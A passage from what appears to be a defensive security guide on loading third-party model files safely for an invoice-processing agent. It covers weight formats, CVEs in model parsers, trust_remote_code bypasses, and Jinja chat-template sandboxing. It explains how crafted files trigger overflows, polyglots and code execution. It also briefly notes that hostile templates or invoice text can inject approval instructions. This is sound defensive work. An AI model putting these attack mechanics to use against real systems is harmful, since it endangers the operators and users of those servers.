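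For the invoice agent, the company can use a scanner to reject files but not to justify loading one. It should treat an alarm, a crash or an unreadable archive as a reason to choose another model. If the file passes, the company should still load it in weights-only mode, using PyTorch 2.10 or later in an environment that contains none of the model publisher's packages. In the proof, the company then cites the four assumptions about the loader and leaves out the scan.

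## Data-only weight formats and the programs that read them

A model's weights are numbers, so a weight file doesn't need to contain instructions. A data-only format can express numbers and labels but contains nothing for the program that reads it to run. The company that loads such a file needs a reading program without dangerous bugs, but not a list of approved functions. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face designed to replace pickle, is the simplest of these formats in wide use.

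### An 84-byte weight file

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies a file in three parts: eight bytes for the length of the header, the header itself in JSON (a common text format for structured data), and then the raw numbers. The source code of the official reader, docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, includes a tiny example that stores a two-by-two table of zeros:

| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
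| 0–7 | The number 60, lowest byte first | The header is 60 bytes long |
| 8–67 | `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | The tensor `test` holds 32-bit integers in two rows and two columns, and occupies data bytes 0 to 15 |
| 68–83 | Sixteen zero bytes | The four integers |

The offsets count from the start of the data, and the second one points just past the tensor's last byte. A real model has one entry like this per tensor, often hundreds in total. The header may also contain an entry called `__metadata__` with free-form labels, which must all be text.

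Let L be the length of the file, N the length of the header, and b and e the two offsets of a tensor. The official reader, written in Rust, makes these checks:

| Check | In the example | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| L ≥ 8 | 84 ≥ 8 | A file too short to contain a header length |
| N ≤ 100,000,000 | 60 ≤ 100,000,000 | A header big enough to exhaust memory during parsing |
| 8 + N ≤ L | 68 ≤ 84 | A header that runs past the end of the file |
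| b = end of the previous tensor (0 for the first), and b ≤ e | 0 = 0 and 0 ≤ 16 | Gaps and overlaps between tensors |
| e − b = number of elements × bytes per element | 16 − 0 = 4 × 4 | A shape that doesn't match its data |
| 8 + N + last e = L | 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 | Missing data, or extra data after the last tensor |

It also rejects a header that isn't valid JSON or lacks the expected fields, and a shape whose size is too large for the machine's integers.

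Together, the last three checks ensure that every tensor lies inside the file. The first tensor starts at 0, each of the others starts where the previous one ends, and the last one ends at the final byte. A program that copies `e − b` bytes from position `b` therefore can't read outside the file. If an attacker changes the shape in the example to 1,000 by 1,000, the tensor needs 4,000,000 bytes but its offsets span only 16, so the reader rejects the file. If the attacker also changes the second offset to 4,000,000, the total no longer matches the length of the file.

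The specification requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the official reader does not check this. The code for the check is commented out, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0, and version 0.7.0 still lacks it. None of the inequalities depends on the check, but a stricter reader might refuse a file that the official one accepts.

### What the format guarantees

No field in a SafeTensors file can name a function, so the reader never imports or calls anything that the file's author chose. Loading a pickle file does both, even when the file is harmless. A SafeTensors reader therefore has the same contract as a restricted loader: it accepts any file and modifies nothing.

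PyTorch's *Safetensors* project page states that loading such a file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". That is true if the program reading the file is correct, but a memory-safety error in that program could still let the file's author run code, which would make the clause "modifies nothing" false. The clause also requires every program that uses the file to treat the labels as text. A program that evaluated a label as Python could let the file's author run code, as pickle does.

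The format does not restrict the numbers. They may include infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), or encode a model that someone trained to misread invoices. The spending-limit proof already covers both cases because it holds for any reply the model gives.

### The 2023 review

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had the security company Trail of Bits review SafeTensors before they made it their default format. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reports the results. Two consultants spent a week on the Rust library and its Python bindings. They made ten findings and rated none of them high severity. Three were medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined. They rated memory safety "strong" because the library contained no code that switches off Rust's protections and the bindings contained very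 little, but they rated arithmetic and data handling "weak".

The SafeTensors reader that the reviewers examined did not check the file's total length, so anyone could append a second file and create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. Some formats, such as ZIP, tolerate unrelated data at the front. One program could therefore load the file as a SafeTensors model while another loaded the appended part as a Keras model with a backdoor, and a team could test one model and deploy the other. The reviewers demonstrated this with their own report, which is both a valid PDF and a ZIP archive containing four example polyglots.

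The header had a similar ambiguity, because JSON's standards don't specify what happens when two entries have the same name. Python's parser keeps the last one and a popular Go parser keeps the first, so two readers could get different weights from one file. The official reader rejected such files, and the specification now forbids duplicate names.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings by late April 2023. The remaining one was informational. The reviewers wanted the reader to reject empty tensors, but PyTorch produces them. Dahlgren and colleagues also recommended replacing the JSON header with a binary one and adding a signature and a version number at the start of the file. The format still has none of these.

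EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the review had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is a fair description of the library, though the reviewers did find such a flaw in a conversion script that came with it. Two person-weeks of review can't rule out whole classes of flaws in a parser of a few hundred lines, but a machine-checked proof can, so EleutherAI's further claim that nobody can prove the absence of flaws is too pessimistic here.

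On April 8, 2026, SafeTensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch and vLLM, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). The announcement mentions no change to the format or the reader, so the move matters to a proof only if it affects who maintains the code.

### Two flaws in safetensors-cpp

Because the format is so simple, other programmers have written their own readers. One of these, the C and C++ library safetensors-cpp, shows how little the format guarantees without the checks.

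A 75-byte file is enough to trigger the first flaw, with 8 bytes for the header's length, 63 for the header and 4 for the data. The header describes a tensor of one million 32-bit numbers, which would need 4,000,000 bytes, but gives it the offsets 0 and 4. The official reader would reject this file because the offsets span only 4 bytes. The library's C interface loads it, according to *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*. The function that fetches a tensor checks only where the data starts and returns a memory address with no length. A program that relies on the shape then reads almost four megabytes of memory beyond the buffer.

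The library has a function that makes the missing check, but only the unit tests call it. The project also has a fuzzer, which feeds a program many odd inputs to look for crashes, but it covers only the older C++ interface. The report's author notes that an out-of-bounds read doesn't by itself let an attacker run code, and found no other software that uses the C interface. In the invoice agent's process, such a read could crash the program or copy a nearby secret into the model's weights, but it couldn't change `spent`.

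The second flaw is an integer overflow in safetensors-cpp. Unsigned 64-bit integers wrap around to zero at 2^64, so a computer that multiplies 2^42 by 2^22 gets 0. In *SafeTensors C++ Integer Overflow PoC*, rez0 chose three very large dimensions whose product wraps around to 4. The parser therefore reserves 16 bytes, enough for four numbers, and a program that relies on the dimensions then writes more than four million numbers into that space. The file passes every check in the library's validation function, according to *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files*.

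Dahlgren and colleagues had found the same arithmetic error in the official reader three years earlier. The worst outcome they described there was a crash, because Rust checks each access and stops the program before one goes out of bounds. Hugging Face fixed the error with multiplication that reports an overflow.

### GGUF and its parsers

llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models on one's own hardware, use a different format called GGUF. According to its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a file starts with the letters GGUF, a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. Each metadata entry has a name, one of 13 types and a value, which may be an array of further arrays. After these come the descriptions of the tensors, some padding and the numbers. The metadata covers everything needed to run the model, including its vocabulary and chat template,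 so a publisher can distribute a single file.

GGUF is also data-only, because the container contains no instructions to call a function. The program that reads the file stores the chat template only as text. The specification mentions a possible extension that would put the model's graph of operations in the file, which would weaken the data-only guarantee.

The file's creator chooses the length of every string, array and table in the extra metadata, and the parser uses these lengths to reserve memory. Databricks' *ggml gguf file format vulnerabilities* reports that the code didn't check them. If a file gave a size of 2^64 − 1, the parser added 1 and got 0, so it reserved the smallest block available and then copied data into it using the original size. A huge number of tensors could also make the reserved block too small, because the parser multiplied that number to calculate the block's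 size. In February 2024, Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library gguf_fread_str heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* reported that a crafted file could run code by exploiting the function that reads strings.

Developers have kept finding errors of this kind. NVD's *CVE-2025-53630* records an overflow in llama.cpp's main GGUF loading function that allowed reads and writes outside a buffer. The fix did not cover some places in the same file, and attackers could still write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of the buffer, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026). In another flaw from March 2026, crafted dimensions made llama.cpp compute a size of about 4 megabytes for a tensor that needed exabytes. The file then passed the memory checks, which could lead to code execution. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) lists b7824 as the first build with a fix. Only builds b8146 and later include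 the fixes for all of these flaws.

Later reports are less serious or less certain. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) concerns builds up to b5693, in which the GGUF reader can fail an assertion, which normally stops the program. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), a mailing-list post by one person, alleges six flaws in the C++ and Python readers. The post appeared on the day the flaws were discovered, and the one rated critical depends on an overflow on 32-bit systems. However, one of the alleged flaws fits the pattern in safetensors-cpp, because the C++ reader refuses tensors with more than four dimensions while the Python reader has no such limit.

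Ollama's flaw shows that a memory-safe language isn't sufficient either. Ollama is written in Go, which normally checks every array access. When a user asked it to quantize a model (store the weights with less precision), Ollama passed the element count from the file to Go's `unsafe.Slice` function, which skips that check. The server then read past the end of the data and wrote the contents of that memory into the new model. An attacker could use Ollama's own upload function to send that model to another server, according to CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026).

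The leaked memory could include environment variables, API keys and other users' conversations, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), which appears to describe the same flaw. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, and that the attack takes three requests. If the invoice agent's scaffold had started Ollama with the bank key in its environment, an outsider could have stolen the key and made payments without going through the guard. CERT/CC couldn't reach the vendor and wrote on April 22 that no patch existed. The GCVE entry, published 12 days later, lists only versions before 0.17.1 as affected.

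A parser that avoids a format's known danger can still have vulnerabilities of its own. The image-generation library stable-diffusion.cpp parses PyTorch's pickle files with its own C++ code, so a malicious file can't make it call Python functions. But according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47750* (2026), the parser wrote past the end of a buffer if the name after a GLOBAL opcode lacked its closing line break.

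### Formats that carry operations or code

Some model formats store the calculation along with the weights, so a program can run the model without the code for its architecture. A contract that covers only loading isn't enough for these formats, because the operations in the file run at every model call.

TorchScript stores a program in a restricted subset of Python, which PyTorch interprets. TensorFlow's SavedModel stores a graph of TensorFlow operations, some of which read and write files. If the process has permission, a SavedModel could therefore overwrite the guard's source file while computing a reply. This would break the frame condition even though TensorFlow was working as designed.

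A Keras file describes the model's layers and usually keeps the weights in HDF5, a general scientific data format. It can also contain Python code in Lambda layers, as the malicious Keras models described earlier did. Even without such code, the company would be trusting a large parser. Hugging Face's comparison of formats, which its author calls personal and probably biased, lists 210,000 lines of code for the HDF5 library and about 400 for SafeTensors. It also lists past memory errors in HDF5 but rates them far less serious than pickle's security problem.

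ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a graph, but builds it from a standard list of mathematical operations. It is closer to data-only than the other three as long as the runtime loads no extension libraries. ONNX's underlying encoding limits a file to two gigabytes, so large models keep their weights in separate files and refer to them by path. The program that reads the model has to check that these paths stay inside the model's folder.

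| Format | What a file can express | What the company must trust | Known flaws and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Calls to any Python function on the machine | The file, or a restricted loader and its approved functions | Malicious models on public hubs; two flaws in weights-only mode |
| SafeTensors | Numbers, shapes and text labels | The official reader and its Python bindings | Missing checks, fixed in 2023; memory errors in safetensors-cpp |
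| GGUF | Numbers and typed metadata, including a vocabulary and a chat template | llama.cpp's C++ parser or Ollama's Go loader | Repeated overflows in llama.cpp; memory leak in Ollama |
| TorchScript | Weights and a program | PyTorch's interpreter and every operation it offers | Probably the way around weights-only mode in CVE-2025-32434 |
| SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | TensorFlow and every operation it offers | Graphs can read and write files by design |
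| Keras | Weights, layer descriptions and sometimes Python code | Keras, the HDF5 library and any code in the file | Malicious Lambda layers; memory errors in HDF5 |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of standard operations | The parser, the runtime and any extension libraries | Paths that lead outside the model's folder |

For the invoice agent, loading SafeTensors files with the official reader requires trusting the least software. GGUF is a reasonable choice if llama.cpp runs in a separate process from the scaffold, where a parser error can't reach `spent` or the bank key. The company should treat files in the four formats that contain operations as programs and run them in isolation too.

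### Converting a pickle file

If the model exists only as a pickle file, the company can convert it to SafeTensors. But the converter has to load the pickle file to read the weights, so any code in the file runs during the conversion. Dahlgren and colleagues found this problem in the SafeTensors repository's conversion script but left its severity undetermined. The script loaded pickle files without restrictions, and its documentation described the output as safe without warning that the conversion itself was unsafe. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message. The reviewers had also suggested turning on weights-only mode or removing the script.

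The company can sensibly do the conversion in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, no credentials and no access to its other files. Weights-only mode should also be on, in PyTorch 2.10 or later, since PT Security's *CVE-2026-24747* describes the memory flaw in older versions as "fully weaponized". If the mode rejects a legitimate model, the company can turn it off inside this machine, where any code in the file would have no credentials or other company files to steal. After the conversion, the company copies out the SafeTensors file and deletes the machine.

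The copied file is still untrusted, since hostile code on the machine could have written anything into it. But the official reader checks its structure, and altered weights can only produce different replies. The conversion has turned a program that nobody could vouch for into data that the proof can abstract. SafeTensors keeps the tensors but not the Python classes around them, which the company may need, so the code that builds the network has to come from a source the company trusts.

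The old pickle file remains dangerous as long as some program might load it. Hugging Face's Transformers library loads SafeTensors files by default when a repository offers both formats, according to EleutherAI. If the SafeTensors file is missing or has an unexpected name, the library may load the pickle file instead, but setting `use_safetensors=True` makes it fail. An older script may also load the pickle file by name. Deleting the pickle file from a Hugging Face repository removes it only from the current version, and anyone who requests an earlier version still gets it. The company should put the converted file in a new repository that has never contained the pickle file, record its hash, and have its servers load the model only from there.

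## Configuration, tokenizer and template files that come with the weights

A SafeTensors file usually comes in a folder with a configuration file, tokenizer files and a chat template, which the server needs to answer a prompt. A GGUF file stores the same information in its metadata.

Any of these files can be dangerous without containing machine instructions. In the cases below, a program imported a label as Python, ran it as a template or used its length without checking it, when it should have treated the label as plain data.

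### Python code in a model repository

A configuration file that only lists dimensions can't describe a new attention mechanism. The model's developers have to publish the code that computes it, so Hugging Face's Transformers library lets a repository include Python files. DeepSeek-R1's repository, for example, includes one that defines the model's configuration class. The `auto_map` entry in the configuration file, `config.json`, specifies which class to load from these files. The library then imports the file containing that class, and the code in it runs with the user's permissions. Transformers is supposed to block such code unless the user changes `trust_remote_code` from its default of `False` to `True`.

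Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined five model-sharing platforms in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. On Hugging Face, they found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%). They identified it by a tag or by file names, so some of these models may load without it. None of the five platforms fully sandboxes the code when a model loads. The researchers also ran several scanners that Hugging Face uses, including PickleScan and ModelScan, and got no warnings about the Python code that loading would run. These tools mainly inspect serialized model files, so a clean scan is no evidence that the Python files next to them are safe. Some developers also wrongly believe that the setting that allows custom code to run only permits the library to load metadata.

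The company can avoid most of this by choosing one of the many models that come without code and leaving the setting off. But vLLM, a widely used inference server, has repeatedly run a repository's code even with the setting off.

### Code that ran with the setting off

CVE-2025-66448 was a flaw in the class that reads the configuration of Nemotron Nano VL, a vision-language model. The class looked up the `auto_map` entry for the model's vision component, fetched the Python class named there and created an object from it without checking `trust_remote_code`. Because the entry can name a different repository, an attacker could publish a harmless-looking model that pointed to malicious code in a second repository, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015*. A user who inspected the first repository would find no Python files. Avoiding Nemotron models probably gave no protection, because the attacker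 writes the configuration file and so chooses the model type it declares.

CVE-2026-22807 affected a more general step, in which vLLM works out at startup which class implements the model. During this step, vLLM imported `auto_map` modules without checking the setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) notes that the code ran before the server handled any request and could be loaded from a local folder. Disconnecting the server from the internet after downloading the model would therefore not have stopped the code from running.

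CVE-2026-4944 is a simpler flaw in two of vLLM's model files, for NemotronVL and KimiK25. The files passed a hardcoded `True` when they loaded a component. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* confirms that this overrode the user's choice even if the user had explicitly written `False`. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, calls the flaw an incomplete fix of the two flaws above. Both earlier fixes were in the code, but OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) explains that the hardcoded values were on code paths that neither fix touched.

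This flaw has two CVE numbers, which makes it harder to tell whether an installation is safe. OSV's March entry, CVE-2026-27893, lists 0.18.0 as the first fixed version. INCIBE's May record, under the second number, lists version 0.14.1 as vulnerable and gives no fixed version. Both describe the same value in the same two files, so the fix in 0.18.0 should cover both numbers. An administrator who looks up only the May record could conclude that no fix exists.

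### A check that disappears

CVE-2026-41523 doesn't involve `trust_remote_code`, but here too a configuration file could choose code. Some models that score pairs of texts name an activation function, one of the mathematical functions inside the network, in their configuration. vLLM imports the module in that name, fetches the function and calls it. To keep this safe, vLLM allowed only names from PyTorch's own collection of network parts. In simplified form, the code was:

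```
assert name.startswith("torch.nn.modules.")
function = import_by_name(name)()
```

An `assert` statement stops the program if its condition is false. Programmers use it to catch mistakes during development, and Python skips it in optimised mode, which a user turns on with a command-line option or an environment variable. The first line then has no effect, and the second accepts any name. The source code alone doesn't show whether the server performs this check, because that depends on how Python was started.

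According to Corgea's *vLLM*, which reproduces the advisory, an attack works only if the victim loads a malicious model of the right type and runs vLLM in optimised mode. The code implies that the attacker also needs a module or function on the victim's machine that does harm without arguments, because the call passes none. The advisory rates the result as arbitrary code execution but gives no example of such a function. It also says that about 20 places in vLLM use the same import function, which does no checks of its own.

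The fix is to replace the `assert` with an `if` statement that raises an error. Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure patterns in Python code, flags every `assert`. But in the custom model code that Siddiq and colleagues scanned on Hugging Face, this rule produced 78% of Bandit's findings, nearly all of them harmless. A reviewer who sees that many warnings can easily miss the one `assert` that guards an import.

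### A field that chose what to download

Another flaw was in the Transformers library. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, the account by its discoverers, traces CVE-2026-4372 through three steps:

1. The library copied every field in `config.json` onto a configuration object, including fields that only the library itself was supposed to set.
2. One of these internal fields selects the code that computes attention. If its value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, the library took it for a package of optimised GPU code, known as a kernel.
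3. The library downloaded that package and imported it, which ran whatever Python code it contained.

None of these steps checked `trust_remote_code`. The developers had anticipated part of the danger, so the library removed the internal field when saving a configuration and replaced the public version with the caller's choice when reading one. But it didn't remove the internal field when reading, which is when the attacker's value arrives.

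Sources disagree about who was exposed. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security limits the flaw to versions from 4.56.0 onwards, and to machines with the optional package `kernels`. The narrower account is more convincing because it identifies the code change that introduced the flaw. Pluto Security also counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over 27 weeks, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` in the same period. It argues that the need for `kernels` concentrated the risk on valuable GPU servers and did not reduce it. By its own figures, the requirement probably reduced the risk as well as concentrating it.

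Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, 2026, within ten days of the report. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one item about kernels, but gave no severity or CVE number. The CVE record appeared 81 days later, so a company that updates only after a CVE record is published would have run the flawed version until late May. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

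The patched library ignores two named internal fields and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside Hugging Face's own collection. Those two names form a denylist, which, like a pickle scanner's, blocks only what it lists. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted fields.

### A setting as a premise

All five flaws have repairs:

| Flaw | Why the code ran | First repaired version |
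|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | One model type's configuration class ignored the setting | vLLM 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | The search for the model's class ignored the setting | vLLM 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-4944, also CVE-2026-27893 | Two model files replaced the setting with `True` | vLLM 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-41523 | Optimised mode removed a check on names | vLLM 0.22.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | An internal field selected a package to download | Transformers 5.3.0 |

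(The version for CVE-2026-41523 comes from NVD.) According to these records, vLLM 0.11.0 had all four of the vLLM flaws at once.

Suppose the company's proof says that loading is safe because `trust_remote_code` is off. The premise it cites is much weaker than the one it needs:

```
cited:    trust_remote_code = False

needed:   for every path from a model file to an import or a call,
          if trust_remote_code = False, the path runs no code
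          that the model's publisher chose
```

Anyone can check the cited premise by reading the command that starts the server, but the needed premise is about the source code of vLLM, Transformers and every library they use. In all five cases, the needed premise could be false even when the cited one was true. Each repair to vLLM closed the reported paths, but the needed premise stayed false until at least the next repair, and nobody has shown that it is true now.

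Testing the setting helps a little. The company could build a model folder whose Python file only writes a marker to disk, load it on an isolated machine with the setting off, and check for the marker. This test would probably have caught CVE-2026-22807, which affected a step that every model goes through. It would have missed the fixed values in the NemotronVL and KimiK25 files unless the test model was one of those types.

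The company can also remove what these flaws depend on. If the loading process has no network access, it can't fetch the second repository in CVE-2025-66448 or the kernel package in CVE-2026-4372. If the model's folder contains no Python files, the loader has no local code to import through CVE-2026-22807 or CVE-2026-4944. The machine should also start with an empty download cache, because Siddiq and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant code there, and a later load will run it without network traffic.

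None of these measures would stop CVE-2026-41523, because it uses modules already installed on the machine. A short script can stop it by checking `config.json` against a list of the fields that the chosen model needs and the values each may take, and rejecting the file if it finds anything else. Dimensions have to be whole numbers within a sensible range, and any class or function name has to match one the company has approved. The script also has to check nested parts of the file, since the entry in CVE-2025-66448 was inside the settings for the vision component.

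The proof can then rely on three facts that somebody can check without reading vLLM's source code: the folder contains no Python files, the process has no network access while it loads the model, and the configuration contains only approved fields and values. These facts don't prove that loading is harmless, because the server could still mishandle an approved value. But a new way to bypass `trust_remote_code` would no longer be enough for an attack.

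### Hostile vocabulary files

A tokenizer's files are mostly lists of text, and the value-only assumption still holds if an attacker changes only that text. Swapping the vocabulary entries for the digits 1 and 9 could turn a bill for 1,000 euros into a payment of 9,000, but the guard would check the 9,000 like any other amount. The serious flaws are in the code that copies and measures the entries, and much of that code is written in C or C++.

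SentencePiece is a tokenizer library from Google that many language models use. Its flaw, CVE-2026-1260, came from mixing two conventions for storing text. C programs traditionally mark the end of a text with a zero byte. SentencePiece stored the length of each dictionary entry separately, so its entries didn't need that byte. But when it built a lookup structure from them, it passed only their addresses to a function that read from each address until it found a zero byte. If the file's author had left none, the function read past the entry into whatever came next in memory.

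The fix also passes the lengths. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-1260* (2026) lists crashes, leaked information and code execution as possible results, and names 0.2.1 as the first fixed version. Reading too far directly explains the crashes and leaks, but code execution would also require a write, which the report describes only as potential. A company that updates the Python package should also rebuild any C++ program that links the library, because the program may contain its own copy of the old code.

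If the scaffold imports SentencePiece to count prompt tokens, the flaw is in the guard's process even though the company has isolated the server. Counting characters gives a rough estimate of the prompt's length without a tokenizer.

In llama.cpp, CVE-2025-49847 is an error in a single comparison. When the program copies a vocabulary entry into a buffer, it first checks whether the entry fits. The length of the entry is an unsigned 64-bit number, which can be very large but never negative. The size of the buffer is a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. To compare them, the code converted the length to the smaller type:

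```
if (length < (int32_t) size)      // length: the buffer, size: the entry
    refuse
copy size bytes into the buffer
```

A length of 3,000,000,000 doesn't fit into a signed 32-bit number. The conversion keeps the lowest 32 bits, and the computer reads these as 3,000,000,000 − 2^32, or −1,294,967,296. With a buffer of 8 bytes, the check works like this:

| Length of the entry | After conversion | Is 8 less than this? | What the program does |
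|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | No | Copies 5 bytes, which fit |
| 12 | 12 | Yes | Refuses |
| 3,000,000,000 | −1,294,967,296 | No | Copies 3,000,000,000 bytes into a buffer of 8 |

The copy uses the original length, so the program writes almost three gigabytes past the end of the buffer. A write that long will usually reach memory that the process doesn't own, and the operating system will then stop the program. A crash is therefore the most likely result, but OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) also lists potential code execution. The file would have to be at least as large as the entry, but many model files are larger than three gigabytes, so its size wouldn't look suspicious.

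The correct check compares the numbers in the larger type, where 8 is less than 3,000,000,000, so the program refuses the entry. A limit on entry length would also have caught the attack, because no real vocabulary needs an entry of even a million bytes. llama.cpp fixed the comparison in build b5662.

### Hostile text and hostile timing

A vocabulary attack requires a malicious model file. If the company has recorded the hashes of files it trusts, nobody can substitute another vocabulary later. Those hashes don't prevent an attack using CVE-2025-52566, because the attack is in the prompt and can work even if every file on the server is genuine. llama.cpp's tokenizer again mixed signed and unsigned numbers, this time when it compared the number of tokens with the space reserved for them. NVD's *CVE-2025-52566 Detail* (2025) describes how carefully prepared text could make the tokenizer write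 past the end of the buffer.

If the scaffold ran llama.cpp in its own process, a supplier's invoice might overwrite `spent` before the model had computed anything. As a simple defence, the company can refuse invoices longer than, say, 100,000 characters. That limit would prevent the overwrite if the flaw requires a count beyond the range of a signed 32-bit number, as the vocabulary flaw does. But it doesn't replace the fix in build b5721.

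Neither the files nor the text needs to be hostile in CVE-2026-43632. llama.cpp's server has an option, `--sleep-idle-seconds`, that releases the model from memory when nobody has used it for a while. Most requests wait in a queue that the main thread controls, but six endpoints that use the vocabulary bypass it. (An endpoint is an address on the server that accepts one kind of request.) A fault can then develop as follows:

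1. A request to count or convert tokens arrives, and a worker thread checks that the vocabulary is available.
2. The worker thread releases the lock that protects the vocabulary.
3. The main thread decides that the server is idle and frees the memory that holds the vocabulary.
4. The worker thread goes on reading at the old address, where the program may by now have stored something else.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) lists a crash or potential code execution as the result. An attacker would have to send requests around the time the server goes idle, and could try as often as the server allowed. A correct server would hold the lock until the worker finished, or queue these requests like the others.

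| Flaw | What the attacker controls | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece, CVE-2026-1260 | The tokenizer's model file | Version 0.2.1 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2025-49847 | The vocabulary in a GGUF file | Build b5662 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2025-52566 | The text of a prompt | Build b5721 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-43632 | The timing of requests | INCIBE's August 2026 record names no repaired build |

The race condition affects llama.cpp builds b7492 to b9060. That range includes b8146, the first build with all the GGUF fixes described earlier, so a company that updated to protect itself from malicious weight files may have introduced the race condition. It can avoid the flaw by leaving the idle option unset, but the model then stays in memory.

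### Why a chat template is a program

The scaffold sends a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user", and each model family uses its own markers to separate them. A typical chat template therefore loops over the messages, writes each one after a marker for its role, and ends with the marker that opens the model's answer. Many templates also have conditions, for example to format a list of tools only if the scaffold has sent one.

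Most of these templates use Jinja, a Python template language originally used mainly for web pages. A Jinja template can contain loops, conditions, variables and expressions, and expressions can look up attributes of Python objects and call functions. In an ordinary Jinja environment, this lets the template's author run shell commands on the server. Python objects have attributes that lead to their classes and functions, and from some functions an expression can reach the module that starts other programs.

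The supplier's invoice doesn't normally have this power. Jinja inserts it as a value and doesn't evaluate it, even if it contains Jinja code. The danger comes from the publisher, or from anyone who has altered the template. (If a server first pasted the invoice into the template and then ran the result, the supplier would be an author too.)

Jinja also offers a sandboxed environment, which blocks attributes that could let template code reach objects outside the template, such as those whose names begin with an underscore. A stricter version also prevents the template from changing the lists and dictionaries it receives. The loops and conditions in a normal chat template work in both.

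Even in the sandbox, a malicious template can leave out the invoice, insert a different amount, add an instruction to approve everything, or keep the server busy with nested loops. The proof already covers these attacks, since the first three can only change the reply and a timeout handles the last. A sandboxed template therefore fits the contract for `call_model`, provided that the sandbox works. If the template runs in the scaffold's process, the sandbox belongs in the TCB. Jinja's developers have had to fix several escapes from it.

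### SGLang's reranking endpoint

SGLang, another inference server, rendered some templates without the sandbox. The flaw, CVE-2026-5760, was in the endpoint for reranking, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, traced it to a function that created an ordinary Jinja environment. An attacker could put a malicious template in the metadata of a GGUF file, with a phrase that made SGLang use the vulnerable code. Once a victim loaded the model and a request reached the endpoint, the server ran the attacker's Python code.

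The GGUF parser correctly stored the template as text, but SGLang later ran that text as a program. A company that loaded the model on an isolated machine and watched for suspicious activity would have seen none until someone sent a request, even a harmless one, to the reranking endpoint.

SGLang merged a fix on April 29, 2026, and included it in version 0.5.11, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760*, links to the same code change. SGLang now uses the stricter sandbox for this endpoint, as CERT/CC had recommended. CERT/CC received no reply from SGLang's maintainers, and its note reports no patch because it was last updated two days before the fix.

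Wiz compares the flaw to one from 2024 in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. That library also took the chat template from a GGUF file and rendered it in an ordinary Jinja environment (CVE-2024-34359). Its developers switched to the sandbox in version 0.2.72, so the fix was public about two years before the SGLang disclosure. Like `trust_remote_code`, a sandbox protects only the code paths that use it, and a server may render templates in more than one place.

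The company can search the server's source code for every place that creates a Jinja environment and check that each uses the sandbox. It can confirm this with a harmless test template that tries to read a private attribute of one of the messages. A sandboxed environment blocks the read, while an ordinary one inserts the value into the prompt. The test has to cover each endpoint that renders templates, since testing only SGLang's chat endpoint could not have revealed the flaw in reranking.

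The invoice agent may not need the publisher's template. Each of its prompts contains only one instruction and one invoice, so a few lines in the scaffold can add the model's markers and send the text to an endpoint that accepts plain text. A supplier could then imitate a marker in an invoice to make some of the invoice text look like an instruction, but that affects only the reply. The publisher's template would still be in the GGUF file, and another endpoint might render it, so the company should delete the template from the file's metadata, record the new file's hash, and block the endpoints that the agent doesn't use.

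## Inference servers and tool-call parsers

Blocking unused endpoints keeps attackers from reaching some of the server's code, but the invoice agent still needs one endpoint and all the code behind it. Malicious data can reach that code through a request, a message from another process, or the model's own output.

### How a server computes a reply

A typical inference server such as vLLM has a scheduler between the front end and the workers described earlier. It selects which waiting requests the GPUs process next and reserves cache space for them. The scheduler, the workers (usually one process per GPU) and the sampler run again for each new token, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The result then goes back to the front end, which also runs any tool-call parser.

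On a single machine, one or two processes can do all of this. Operators of large models speed it up by putting workers on several machines, giving the cache its own server, or using separate machines for reading prompts (prefill) and generating replies (decode). Each split adds a network port and a message format that the receiving software has to parse.

The invoice agent's server can receive hostile input even though only the company's own scaffold calls it, because each request contains text that a supplier wrote. Security advisories usually rate a flaw by who can send the server a request, so they can understate the risk to this agent.

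### Hostile content in a request

If suppliers can send scanned invoices, the scaffold also forwards images, which the server has to decode. CVE-2026-22778, a flaw in vLLM, combined an information leak with a memory error in this kind of decoding code.

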